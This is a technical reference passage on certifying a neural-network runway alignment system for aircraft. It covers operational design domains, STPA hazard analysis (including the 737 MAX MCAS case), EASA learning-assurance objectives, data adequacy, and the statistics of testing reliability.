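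Comparing lists cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from all of them. The FHA method used here considers loss and undetected malfunction, but the system could also work perfectly and switch itself on at the wrong time, such as during a take-off or while the pilot is deliberately steering towards a taxiway. An experienced reviewer might think of this under "malfunction", but nothing in the published lists would prompt them to.

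### Writing down the operational design domain

The training-data requirement refers to the "foreseeable operating conditions", which Paul and colleagues do not list for the runway system. They assign the listing to a group that includes the customer, safety engineers, AI engineers and the regulator. Until that group lists the conditions, the developers can't know which images to collect and the reviewer can't know which are missing.

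*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the written version for PYCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and advises them how to avoid it. Existing systems of this kind look up the advice in very large tables. PYCASX uses neural networks to compress the tables, with one network for climbing or descending and another for turning.

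Following EASA's terms, Werner and colleagues first write an "operational domain" for the whole system and then an ODD for each machine-learning constituent (the trained model and its data processing, treated as one unit). Both are tables. Each row gives an attribute, its permitted values, and a qualifier, "include" or "exclude". The system has to work under every combination of the included values, and the crew must not use it under an excluded one. The system's table includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, for example, and excludes adverse weather. The ODD adds a column for the statistical distribution of each attribute and another for the sensor that supplies it. These rows come from the ODD of the climb-or-descend network:

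| Group | Applies to | Qualifier | Attribute | Value | Distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Airspace | Include | Flight rules | Instrument, visual | Blank | Blank |
| Dynamic elements | Other aircraft | Include | Vertical rate | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | Blank | Radio broadcast (ADS-B) |
| Dynamic elements | Other aircraft | Include | Altitude relative to own aircraft | −10,000 to 10,000 ft | Blank | Blank |
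| Dynamic elements | Other aircraft | Include | Time until loss of separation | 0 to 60 s | Blank | Blank |
| Dynamic elements | Own aircraft | Include | Pilot reaction time | 0 s | Constant | Blank |
| Operating parameters | Own aircraft | Include | GPS inaccuracy | None | Constant | GPS |

The engineers derive the ODD from the system's table by removing some rows and translating the remaining conditions into the network's inputs. This network uses the altitude difference between the two aircraft, not their absolute altitudes. If one climbs at 5,000 feet a minute while the other descends at the same rate, the gap between them changes by 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds the network looks ahead, which gives the range in the table.

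Werner and colleagues compare their ODD for the turning network with one that an EASA research project wrote for the same kind of system. The earlier ODD has six numerical ranges for the time, angles, speeds and distance of an encounter. It does not mention the type of aircraft, so developers could fill the training data with helicopters and still comply. It also leaves out how fast the aircraft can turn, which affects the best advice.

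A longer table can still be wrong. This one sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, an assumption carried over from earlier research. Read literally, this puts every human pilot outside the ODD. The table also assumes that GPS is never wrong. Most of the distributions are blank because Werner and colleagues had not yet collected the data, and without the distributions nobody can work out how often the network will be wrong in service. The method's riskiest rule may be its assumption that unlisted attributes do not affect the system. It makes an oversight look the same as a considered decision, and the developers have to check the assumption later.

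A table for the runway system would need rows for daylight, rain, the state of the paint, tyre marks, the position of each camera, and the range of speeds, distances and headings at touchdown. If the network proved too inaccurate at night, the engineers could change "night" from "include" to "exclude", and the airline could not then use the system at night.

Writing these rows is harder for a network that reads camera images than for one that issues collision warnings. The PYCASX networks receive a few numbers, and a simple program can check whether each is within its range. No single pixel of a runway image shows whether it is raining. Werner and colleagues say that conditions such as rain, which affect the network's input only indirectly, still belong in the ODD and in the training data. The input filter has to detect from the pixels alone whether an image is within the ODD, and Paul and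 colleagues leave open how to define an abnormal image well enough to build such a filter.

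## Analysing unsafe interactions between software, aircraft and crew

An aircraft can crash even when every part works as specified. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers, which are designed to stay locked in flight, therefore did not open. The pilots expected them to open and applied high engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers shut, this power pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

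Leveson and Thomas (2018) use this accident in the *STPA Handbook* to argue that looking for broken parts is not enough. The lock was a sensible protection, and the pilots did what had always worked before. An FHA would probably include "loss of reverse thrust", but that entry would not prompt an engineer to ask what the pilots would do with the engines when the reversers stayed shut.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

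The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a less clear example of unsafe interaction, because a sensor gave false readings in both. But investigators have described the hazard assessment behind them in detail.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors could activate it. If the reading stayed high after the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

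On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots fully countered all but the last few inputs. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensors differed by 59°. In both crashes, which killed 346 people in total, MCAS responded to the readings it received as its designers had specified.

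The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reviewed Boeing's assessment. Boeing's functional hazard assessment (FHA) included MCAS activating when it should not and moving the stabiliser as far as MCAS could move it. Boeing classified this as major, two classes below catastrophic. It expected pilots to notice the moving trim wheel or the heavier control column, trim back immediately, and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if the movement continued. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance.

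Boeing also tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a false sensor reading. In the accidents, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The pilots in the simulator faced none of these warnings. The NTSB found that the crews of both accident flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and neither did the crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault. That crew landed safely, but switched off the electric trim only after several activations.

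The classification affected which designs Boeing could get approved. A major failure condition is allowed to be ten thousand times as frequent as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures covers only catastrophic ones, so a function that depended on one sensor could comply. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed this dependence among nine contributing factors. AirInsight reports that they also noted that Boeing had increased the limit on MCAS commands to 2.5° of stabiliser movement, and that a rating of major did not require a more rigorous analysis. Boeing repeated its simulator assessment after revising MCAS in 2016 and kept the rating. The investigators called the assumptions about the crew "incorrect and inconsistent with the FHA classification of Major", as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing,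 airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

An applicant could make the same mistake with a learned component. If engineers rated a steering error by the runway network as less severe because they expected the pilot to take over, they would need to test that assumption. A fair simulator test would show the cameras a misleading runway and reproduce every alarm and movement that followed. Turning only the nosewheel would repeat Boeing's shortcut by leaving out the other effects of the failure.

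### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts. It treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, issues commands (control actions) and receives feedback about the thing it controls. It uses the feedback to update its process model, which is its picture of what is happening. The pilots in Moscow had a process model in which the thrust reversers were open.

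The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that lead to them. In STPA a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as an aircraft leaving the runway. A brake failure is a possible cause, which the analyst leaves until later.
2. Draw the control structure, showing which controllers can command what and what feedback they receive.
3. Examine each command for unsafe control actions, the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard.
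4. Write loss scenarios that explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe command might not take effect.

Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and they claim that no others are possible. Their example is an automatic brake controller:

- The controller does not give the command. It fails to brake during the landing roll.
- It gives the command when that is unsafe. It brakes during a normal take-off, or brakes harder on one side.
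- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. It starts to brake too long after touchdown.
- It stops too soon or continues too long. It releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

The analyst must state the context of each unsafe action, because braking, for example, is unsafe only in some situations. Reversing the statement gives a requirement, such as "the controller must not brake during a normal take-off".

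STPA is a worst-case method, so an analyst can't dismiss an unsafe control action because a backup exists or because the pilot would probably cope. An analyst applying it to MCAS would have had to write down "MCAS pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is normal" and look for causes, and incorrect feedback is one of the standard causes in the STPA handbook. This is easy to point out after two crashes, and Boeing could have found the scenario and still judged it tolerable.

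### An STPA of the runway alignment system

The short analysis below is an illustration made for this reference and is not part of the study by Paul and colleagues.

The losses are death or injury, and damage to the aircraft. Two hazards lead to them: the aircraft leaves the runway during the landing roll (H1), or it comes too close to a vehicle, another aircraft or an obstacle (H2).

In the piloted version of the design, the pilot can override the autopilot, which takes its steering commands from the flight management system (FMS). The FMS gets feedback from the cameras and networks. The pilot gets feedback from the view ahead, the aircraft's motion and any alert from the FMS.

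The networks supply feedback to the FMS rather than commands, so their errors cause harm by giving the FMS a wrong process model. In an end-to-end system, the network would be the controller, and the analyst would examine its steering commands directly.

| No. | Unsafe control action | Way in which it is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The FMS orders no correction while the aircraft drifts towards the edge | Not given | H1 |
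| 2 | The FMS orders a turn towards the edge when the aircraft is on the centreline | Given when unsafe | H1 |
| 3 | The FMS orders a turn to the centreline while the pilot is steering round a vehicle | Given when unsafe | H2 |
| 4 | The FMS orders a correction only when the wheels are already close to the edge | Too late | H1 |
| 5 | The autopilot holds a turn after the aircraft has regained the right heading | Too long | H1 |
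| 6 | The pilot does not override the autopilot while it steers towards the edge | Not given | H1 |

Number 3 is a case of the mistimed activation that is missing from the published FHA.

The second unsafe control action can occur without any part breaking. Suppose the aircraft lands on a wet runway, 45 metres wide, with the sun low in front of it. Glare hides the centreline, but the painted line along the right edge is still visible. The published network's images are especially vulnerable to glare, because each of their 128 pixels is the average of only the 16 brightest pixels in a block of 256. Two of the three networks mistake the edge line for the centreline, so their position estimates are about 22 metres too far left. The filters accept the images because they resemble the training data closely enough.

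Each part then behaves as designed:

- The networks produce estimates from unfamiliar images, and their developers expect some wrong answers.
- The FMS follows the two estimates that agree, assuming that it uses a majority vote. It gives no alert, if its requirement to announce a failure when all three inputs "disagree" for ten cycles means that each must differ from the other two.
- The autopilot carries out the order and turns the aircraft 5° to the right.
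- The pilot watches for alerts, as instructed, and hears none. A steering correction just after touchdown looks normal, because making such corrections is what the system is for.

At 50 metres a second, an aircraft pointing 5° off the centreline moves about 4.4 metres sideways every second. If its outer wheels are 4 metres from its centre, they start 18.5 metres from the edge. A pilot who reacts after three seconds, the time Boeing assumed for MCAS according to AirlineRatings, has about 5 metres left and little more than a second to turn the aircraft back.

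The scenario leads to requirements missing from the published list. The FMS should warn the pilot if even one input differs from the others by more than a set distance. It should limit how sharply the aircraft can turn at speed, and check the result against a source that does not use cameras, such as a radio landing beam. The alert also needs a limit in seconds. Ten cycles take one second at ten images a second, but at one image a second, the rate used to record the training data, they would take ten seconds, and the aircraft would be on the grass by then.

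The FHA line for a "hazardously misleading correction" already covers the outcome of this scenario. STPA adds an explanation of how the voting rule, the missing alert and the pilot's reaction time combine to produce it.

### Comparisons with other methods

Besides FHA and fault trees, engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they start from the individual parts and work out what would happen if each one failed.

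Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure, and that it took much less time and money. These are strong claims from people who developed and teach the method, and the handbook mostly refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. The most persuasive comparisons involve systems that had already had an accident the analysts did not know about. In some of these, only STPA found the cause.

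A better-documented comparison uses the wheel brake system from the worked example in ARP 4761, the earlier edition of the aviation standard for safety assessment. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report applied STPA to the same system and concluded that STPA identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, quotes this conclusion. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, a paper on the same comparison, argues that the current process is limited for complex, software-intensive aircraft.

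Engineers on the mailing list were more cautious. Matthew Squair pointed out that the comparison was between a worked example and a rerun of it. Another participant, replying in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), warned against overgeneralising but agreed that aviation needs better methods than the traditional ones. Their caution seems right, because a standard's example is meant to teach a procedure, and the second team could also learn from the first team's work. The result is good evidence that STPA leads analysts to ask different questions, but it does not show how many hazards a competent team would miss on a real aircraft.

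*RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps of STPA for neural networks that learn a control policy by trial and error. STPA involves looking for flaws in the control algorithm, but a trained policy has no written algorithm to inspect.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA, with help from language models, to software with machine-learning components. One example it gives of an unsafe control action is an output check that suppresses correct answers. The runway system's input filter could cause a similar problem by rejecting good images while the aircraft drifts. In the paper's method, engineers repeat the analysis after they change the control structure, which would catch hazards introduced by a new safeguard.

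*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) extends STPA to the most capable general-purpose models. It also cites a pilot study at Google on the reliability of the company's services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This suggests that a small STPA can be worth the effort, but the study was not about aircraft, and it is easier to judge what an analysis would have prevented after the incidents have happened.

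### Objections, and when to use STPA

An applicant has to show that a catastrophic failure condition is extremely improbable, but STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities work for parts that fail at random, and that software and people don't fail that way. They add that the calculated figures can be badly wrong. One manufacturer calculated that its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, and two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The reply is convincing for the network and the pilot, because nobody has a trustworthy figure for either. It is less convincing for the cameras and computers, because engineers can measure their failure rates and STPA can't show that they are reliable enough.

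The results also depend on the analyst. In a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Thomas acknowledged that people had been applying STPA without rigorous procedures, and proposed a formal structure. More recently, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) set out a formal way to write loss scenarios, intended to help beginners who get stuck and reviewers looking for gaps. Structure helps an analyst consider every command, but the analyst still has to think of specific conditions, such as low sun on a wet runway. An FHA has the same weakness, as Boeing's assumptions about pilots show.

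Long lists are a more serious practical problem. A system with ten commands, each unsafe in up to four ways and considered in five contexts, gives 200 combinations to examine before anyone writes a scenario. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items can grow exponentially and proposes using language models for the repetitive work. An engineer would still need to check the output for omissions, which are harder to spot than errors.

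The handbook suggests limiting the analysis to about seven to ten hazards and ranking the results by the losses they could cause. Ranking by loss hardly helps with the runway system, because all six unsafe control actions could kill people. Two studies of electric vertical take-off aircraft address this problem. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) proposes a way to rank unsafe control actions, and *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) proposes a way to manage the resulting requirements.

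Engineers should therefore use STPA alongside FHA. The FHA gives them the severity ratings, design assurance levels and probability targets that an authority will expect. STPA is most useful where software, a learned component and a pilot share control. Engineers can start it from a rough control structure before they settle the design, then use the results to add missing failure conditions to the FHA and reconsider severity ratings that depend on the pilot responding quickly. An FHA is probably enough for a simple component that neither controls the aircraft nor informs anyone who does.

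Experts from the FAA, EASA, Brazil's aviation authority, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA jointly evaluated STPA for aircraft development, safety assessment and certification. An applicant who wants credit for an STPA should still agree with the authority beforehand on what it will count towards.

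## Controlling the data and the training

Once the developers of the runway network have written its operational design domain (ODD), they have to obtain images that match it, label them, train the network and convert it to run on the aircraft. A mistake at any of these steps can affect the aircraft's steering. Learning assurance is the planned work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. It takes the place of the low-level requirements and readable code that an inspector would expect in conventional software. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that nobody can judge a model's behaviour separately from the data and learning process behind it.

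### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through testing, from the parts to the whole. In 2020, a joint project between EASA and the company Daedalean turned the V into a W for neural networks (EASA, 2021). In the first half of the W, developers prepare the data, train the model and verify it. In the second half, they implement the trained model on its target computer and verify it again there.

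The W-shaped process applies only to the learned component. The aircraft and its other systems still go through ordinary development assurance, and their requirements determine what the component must achieve.

EASA breaks the process into numbered objectives. Those most relevant to the data and the trained model look like this when applied to the runway network:

| Step | What the developers do | Objective |
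|---|---|---|
| Define the ODD | List the lighting, weather, runways, cameras and speeds | DA-03 |
| Write data requirements | State which images they need, how many, and how accurate the labels must be | DA-04 |
| Collect, label and split the data | Check the images against the requirements throughout, then confirm that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate | DM-07, DM-08 |
| Plan and run the training | Justify the type of network and show that the training is reproducible | LM-07 |
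| Verify the trained model | Measure its performance on the test images and check it against its requirements | LM-09, LM-10 |

DM stands for data management and LM for learning management. Other LM objectives cover statistical guarantees and robustness, which belong to testing. The objective numbers come from slides that EASA (2024) published when Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning was current. EASA (2026) has since released Proposed Issue 03, which adds other AI techniques and more advanced automation, and took comments on it until 12 August 2026. An applicant should check each number against the latest issue before citing it in a certification plan.

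The industry standard for this work, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. The joint committee writing it, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), posted that month, still listed it as under development. Earlier guidance is not a full substitute. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared several existing documents with the draft's learning-assurance objectives, and only three of the documents covered more than half of the objectives.

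### "All known" variations

The runway network's only data requirement is that altered training images cover "all known" variations that "can affect the output". Paul and colleagues intend this requirement to reduce the risk of a hazardously misleading correction, so a reviewer would want to confirm that the developers met it.

The requirement is easier to meet for developers who have thought of fewer conditions. A developer who has never thought about standing water on a runway can comply without a single image of it, while a more careful developer who has thought about it must collect some. "Exercises" is also vague, because it could mean one image of light rain or the whole range from drizzle to downpour. The phrase "can affect the output" excludes little, since almost any change to the pixels will shift the output slightly.

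The problem is worse when variations combine. Ten variations at three strengths each give 59,049 combinations, and the published training set would supply about three images for each, even if the developers spread them evenly.

Developers could make the requirement checkable by replacing "all known" with a numbered list of conditions drawn from the operational design domain (ODD). Each entry would give a range, a minimum number of images, and the other conditions that must occur with it, so a reviewer could count the images for each entry. The list might still omit something important, but pilots and airport staff could point out what is missing, which they can't do when the requirement only says "all known". The developers would also need a rule for adding conditions discovered later.

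Even a perfect list would not be enough, because the requirement covers only what goes into the training. A network can train on a thousand images of rain and still get images of rain wrong. The developers need a separate requirement for how well the network must perform in each condition.

### Measuring whether the data are good enough

EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), partly to find out how an applicant could show that a data set is adequate. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis worked on it from May 2022 to May 2024. They used two definitions:

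- **Completeness:** the data sufficiently cover the whole ODD.
- **Representativeness:** the key characteristics of the data have a similar distribution to the inputs the system will actually receive.

Coverage and representativeness can conflict. The runway training set has almost equal numbers of morning, afternoon, overcast and night images. This covers all four conditions well, but it is representative only of an aircraft that makes about a quarter of its landings at night. If the real figure were 2%, a representative set of the same size would have about 3,600 night images instead of 45,118, and the network would have far fewer examples to learn from in the condition where it performs worst.

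The MLEAP team found more than 80 methods for assessing data and selected about 20 to test, first on simple data sets and then, where possible, on three aviation tasks (transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft). According to MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the results were encouraging overall, but no method was enough alone. None of the tools could isolate even a few of the more than fifteen factors the team had identified as influencing completeness and representativeness, and every result needed an expert to interpret it.

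Searching for missing combinations might be the most useful approach for the runway system. Engineers tag each item of data with a few categories, and a program looks for the broadest combinations with too few examples. Four lighting conditions and three camera positions make twelve combinations, and the published runway data cover only four because every image comes from the right wing. The program would report "nose camera, any lighting" and "left-wing camera, any lighting". The method can't detect a missing condition that has no tag, and its results depend on how many examples count as enough. The MLEAP team tested it mostly on simple data sets.

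Several other methods worked badly or gave ambiguous results:

- For speech, the team wanted to compare recordings by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each recording. They tried four types, and none captured meaning.
- They plotted the collision-avoidance data in a simplified form, on the theory that a complete and representative set would look evenly spread. They already knew that this set was complete, yet the plot showed strong patterns and a heavy imbalance. An uneven plot is therefore poor evidence that data are missing.
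- One group of measures looks at how a trained network separates its categories. Some of these gave clear results on handwritten digits but not on aircraft damage, where the team could find no usable boundary between the network's best and second-best guesses.
- Entropy, a measure of how much information an image contains, gave a quick first look at the damage photographs. But a category with unusual entropy may simply be harder to recognise.

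The team also ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for faulty images and labels, on the damage photographs. Among the 3,659 training images of dents, it flagged 284 as blurry and 143 as near duplicates. It found little wrong with the lightning-strike images, but there were only 28 for training, 6 for validation and 3 for testing. Three test images are too few to show that the system meets its target of detecting more than 95% of damage correctly.

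The MLEAP tests on the damage photographs also suggest that augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing images, may not improve a model. Paul and colleagues require augmentation for the runway data. In the MLEAP tests, it packed the data more densely but covered a smaller area of the plot, which the team interpreted as better completeness but worse representativeness. The team then examined which parts of the network the images activated, saw no difference in the trends after augmentation, and concluded that the model had not learned from it. This was one model on one task, and augmentation often helps elsewhere. But developers could fully meet the runway requirement by adding altered images that make no difference to the network.

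The MLEAP Consortium recommends that developers use the operational design domain (ODD) to decide what data to collect, then use the trained model's mistakes to find out what they missed.

### Labels, splits and training records

The runway images come from a flight simulator, X-Plane 11, which provides the aircraft's exact position, so they are easy to label correctly. Developers who collected real images would have to measure the position separately and match it to each picture. If the aircraft were drifting sideways at 1.7 metres a second and the clocks on the camera and the positioning equipment differed by half a second, every label would be wrong by almost a metre, and the network would learn to reproduce the error.

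The developers then divide the images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare settings, such as the number of layers or how long to train. They keep the test set for the end. Consecutive pictures from a moving aircraft look much alike, so if developers shuffle all the images before dividing them, the test set will contain near copies of training images and the score will be too good. It is safer to keep all the pictures from one run down the runway in the same set. Paul and colleagues do not say which method produced the published sets.

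For certification, Paul and colleagues add a stricter rule that the people who qualify the network must use data its developers have never used, and must not see the development data. Otherwise the developers might tune the network to the qualification data, or the people qualifying it might bias the test towards a pass or a fail. The published test images could not serve as qualification data for a real product, because anyone can download them and developers have already compared five models on them.

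Training also has to be under configuration control, which means recording the exact version of everything that affects the result, including the images, labels, code, settings and random starting weights. The published network's record would include its layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 nodes, its two outputs, and its 200 training epochs (passes through the data). Without this record, an engineer who finds 500 wrong labels can't tell which versions of the network were trained on them.

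### What the runway network's scores show

The network's creators trained one model on each of four lighting conditions and a fifth on all four together. Paul and colleagues chose the fifth for their study. It had 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images. Each score below is a mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Training images | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
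|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The afternoon model performs well on morning and overcast images, but its score is 21 times worse at night. Daytime tests alone would not have revealed this. Training on all four conditions reduces the night score to 15.7, which is better than the night-only model's score. The daytime images therefore seem to help at night, although the improvement may come simply from having four times as many images. The combined model does worse on overcast images, where its score is more than twice that of the model trained only on them.

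The all-conditions model scores about 6.4 averaged over the whole test set, but this average doesn't describe its performance on either day or night images. The average also depends on the mix of images, and would fall to about 4.5 if one test image in ten were from the night. Developers should therefore set and report a separate limit for each condition.

Paul and colleagues take the last row as a sign that the model can generalise across lighting conditions. This seems generous, because the model had trained on all four. A better test would be to train a model on three conditions and try it on the fourth. The table has no such result, and the single-condition rows suggest that a model trained without night data would perform poorly at night. The table also has no column for rain, snow or a low sun.

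An engineer also can't tell from a score how large the distance or heading error is, because each score adds the squares of the two. If the units are metres and degrees, a night score of 15.7 could come from a typical error of 4 metres with a perfect heading, or of 4° with a perfect distance. On a 45-metre-wide runway, an aircraft that settles 4 metres off the centreline is still well inside the edges, but one that stays pointing 4° off keeps drifting towards one of them. The weighting between the two errors also depends arbitrarily on the units. If the developers had measured angles in radians, the same 4° would have added only 0.005 to the score.

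All the images show one simulated runway, number 04 at Grant County International Airport, from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna 208B. The proposed system has three cameras, so two of its three networks would use viewpoints missing from the data. Testing cannot reveal this problem, because the test images show the same runway from the same camera. A network that had learned to rely on a dark patch of asphalt found only on that runway would score just as well.

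Nobody has worked out what score would be safe, either. An engineer would start at the edge of the runway and work back to the allowable error. In the earlier example of glare on a wet runway, the outer wheels had 18.5 metres to spare. If the engineer reserved 10 of those for crosswind and slow steering, the distance estimate could be wrong by up to 8.5 metres. The useful results would then be how often the error exceeds 8.5 metres and for how long at a time, neither of which can be recovered from an average. The MLEAP team similarly criticises common metrics, such as mean squared error, for measuring a model's technical performance but leaving out what the larger system needs.

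The network's creators shrank the images so that they could analyse the network with a mathematical verification tool; they were not building a product. The results are useful evidence that lighting matters a great deal, but an applicant would need new data to support a safety claim.

### Moving the network to the aircraft

After verifying the trained model, engineers convert it for the onboard computer and check that it still behaves the same way. Paul and colleagues propose running the qualification data through the network twice, once after all training and pruning and again on the target computer or a suitable substitute. Others check the model at more stages, including after compilation. Two checks take less work, but if the second fails, more steps could have caused the failure.

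The engineers should set a limit beforehand on how much the two versions' outputs may differ, then compare them image by image. Two versions can have the same average error but produce very different outputs for a few images, and a few bad outputs in a row are enough to steer an aircraft the wrong way.

Comparisons between the trained and deployed networks also need to start from the raw camera pictures. The camera units crop and adjust each picture before the network receives it, and Paul and colleagues leave that step to be verified by the conventional process for those units. If a camera unit cropped pictures slightly differently from the training software, the network would receive images that differed from its training images, even if every weight had been copied correctly. A comparison that started from processed images would miss this fault.

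## Testing and proving what a trained network does

A network can still make mistakes about runways even if moving it to the aircraft's computer doesn't change it. Engineers can test the network by running it on examples and counting its mistakes, or they can prove mathematically that certain mistakes can't happen. Most of the evidence comes from testing, and how much testing engineers need depends on the failure rate they want to claim.

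### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a system runs for *n* hours without failing. If it fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of *n* clean hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. Engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

| Failure rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
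| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

If the system fails once during the test, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the engineers need nearly 60% more hours. Test hours would accumulate slowly for the runway system because it works only during the landing roll. If each roll lasts 30 seconds, even the first row takes 360,000 landings.

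Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional programs at NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

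They also examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. The first is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from a program's past failures to predict how reliable it will be after engineers fix it. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

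The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. As with the three camera networks, voting achieves very low failure rates only if the errors are independent, but people make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can't establish independence at these levels either, because if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century-long test would probably miss it.

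The argument has assumptions:

- The tester treats the software as a black box and learns nothing from its insides.
- The chance of failure per input is constant. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing chance would need even more testing.
- The test inputs resemble those in service, and the tester can tell a right output from a wrong one.
- The system handles inputs at a realistic rate. A program that received one input a month, and took a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet the target after 16 days of testing. Flight controls typically handle ten or more inputs a second.

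Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He worries that developers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk where they could have measured it. These positions are compatible, since a few months of testing can support a claim of 10⁻³ and a fleet of test systems could support 10⁻⁵, but testing cannot support a claim of 10⁻⁹.

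A neural network's error rate is easier to measure than that of good conventional software, because the network is wrong more often. A network that misreads one image in a thousand will make about a hundred errors in 100,000 images, which is enough to study. The difficulty comes when an applicant combines that network with other parts and claims a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for the whole system.

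### What a test set can guarantee

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a model could perform on new inputs than on the data its developers measured it on. EASA asks applicants for such bounds in its objective LM-04, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose engineers count an estimate as an error if it is more than 8.5 metres out. Let *p* be the network's true error rate, *p̂* the rate they measure on *n* test images, and ε the margin they will accept:

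$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, they set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for *n*, which gives about 18,450 images. If they measured an error rate of 3%, the true rate would be between 2% and 4%. A margin ten times narrower needs a hundred times as many images.

The formula doesn't depend on the network, so it applies equally to a small network, a huge one or random guessing. But it holds only if the developers fixed the model before they saw the test data. If they try five models on the same images and choose the best, the number of images required rises to about 26,500.

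It also needs independent images, and images from a moving aircraft are not independent. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) found that the errors of a landing system built by their company, Daedalean, typically stayed correlated for about three seconds. At six images a second, a million images then count as roughly 55,000 independent ones. If the runway network's errors stayed correlated for as long, its 26,396 test images, recorded at one a second, would count as about 8,800, and the margin would widen from 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points.

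The most important requirement is that the test images come from the same mix of conditions as the images in service. Imagine a network that is wrong on 1% of daytime images and 20% of night images. Engineers who tested it on 18,450 daytime images would measure an error rate of about 1% and conclude that the true rate was at most about 2%. An airline that made a quarter of its landings at night would see an error rate of almost 6%. The 2% limit would still be correct for daytime images, but testing more of those images would only make the engineers more confident in a limit that didn't apply to the airline's landings as a whole.

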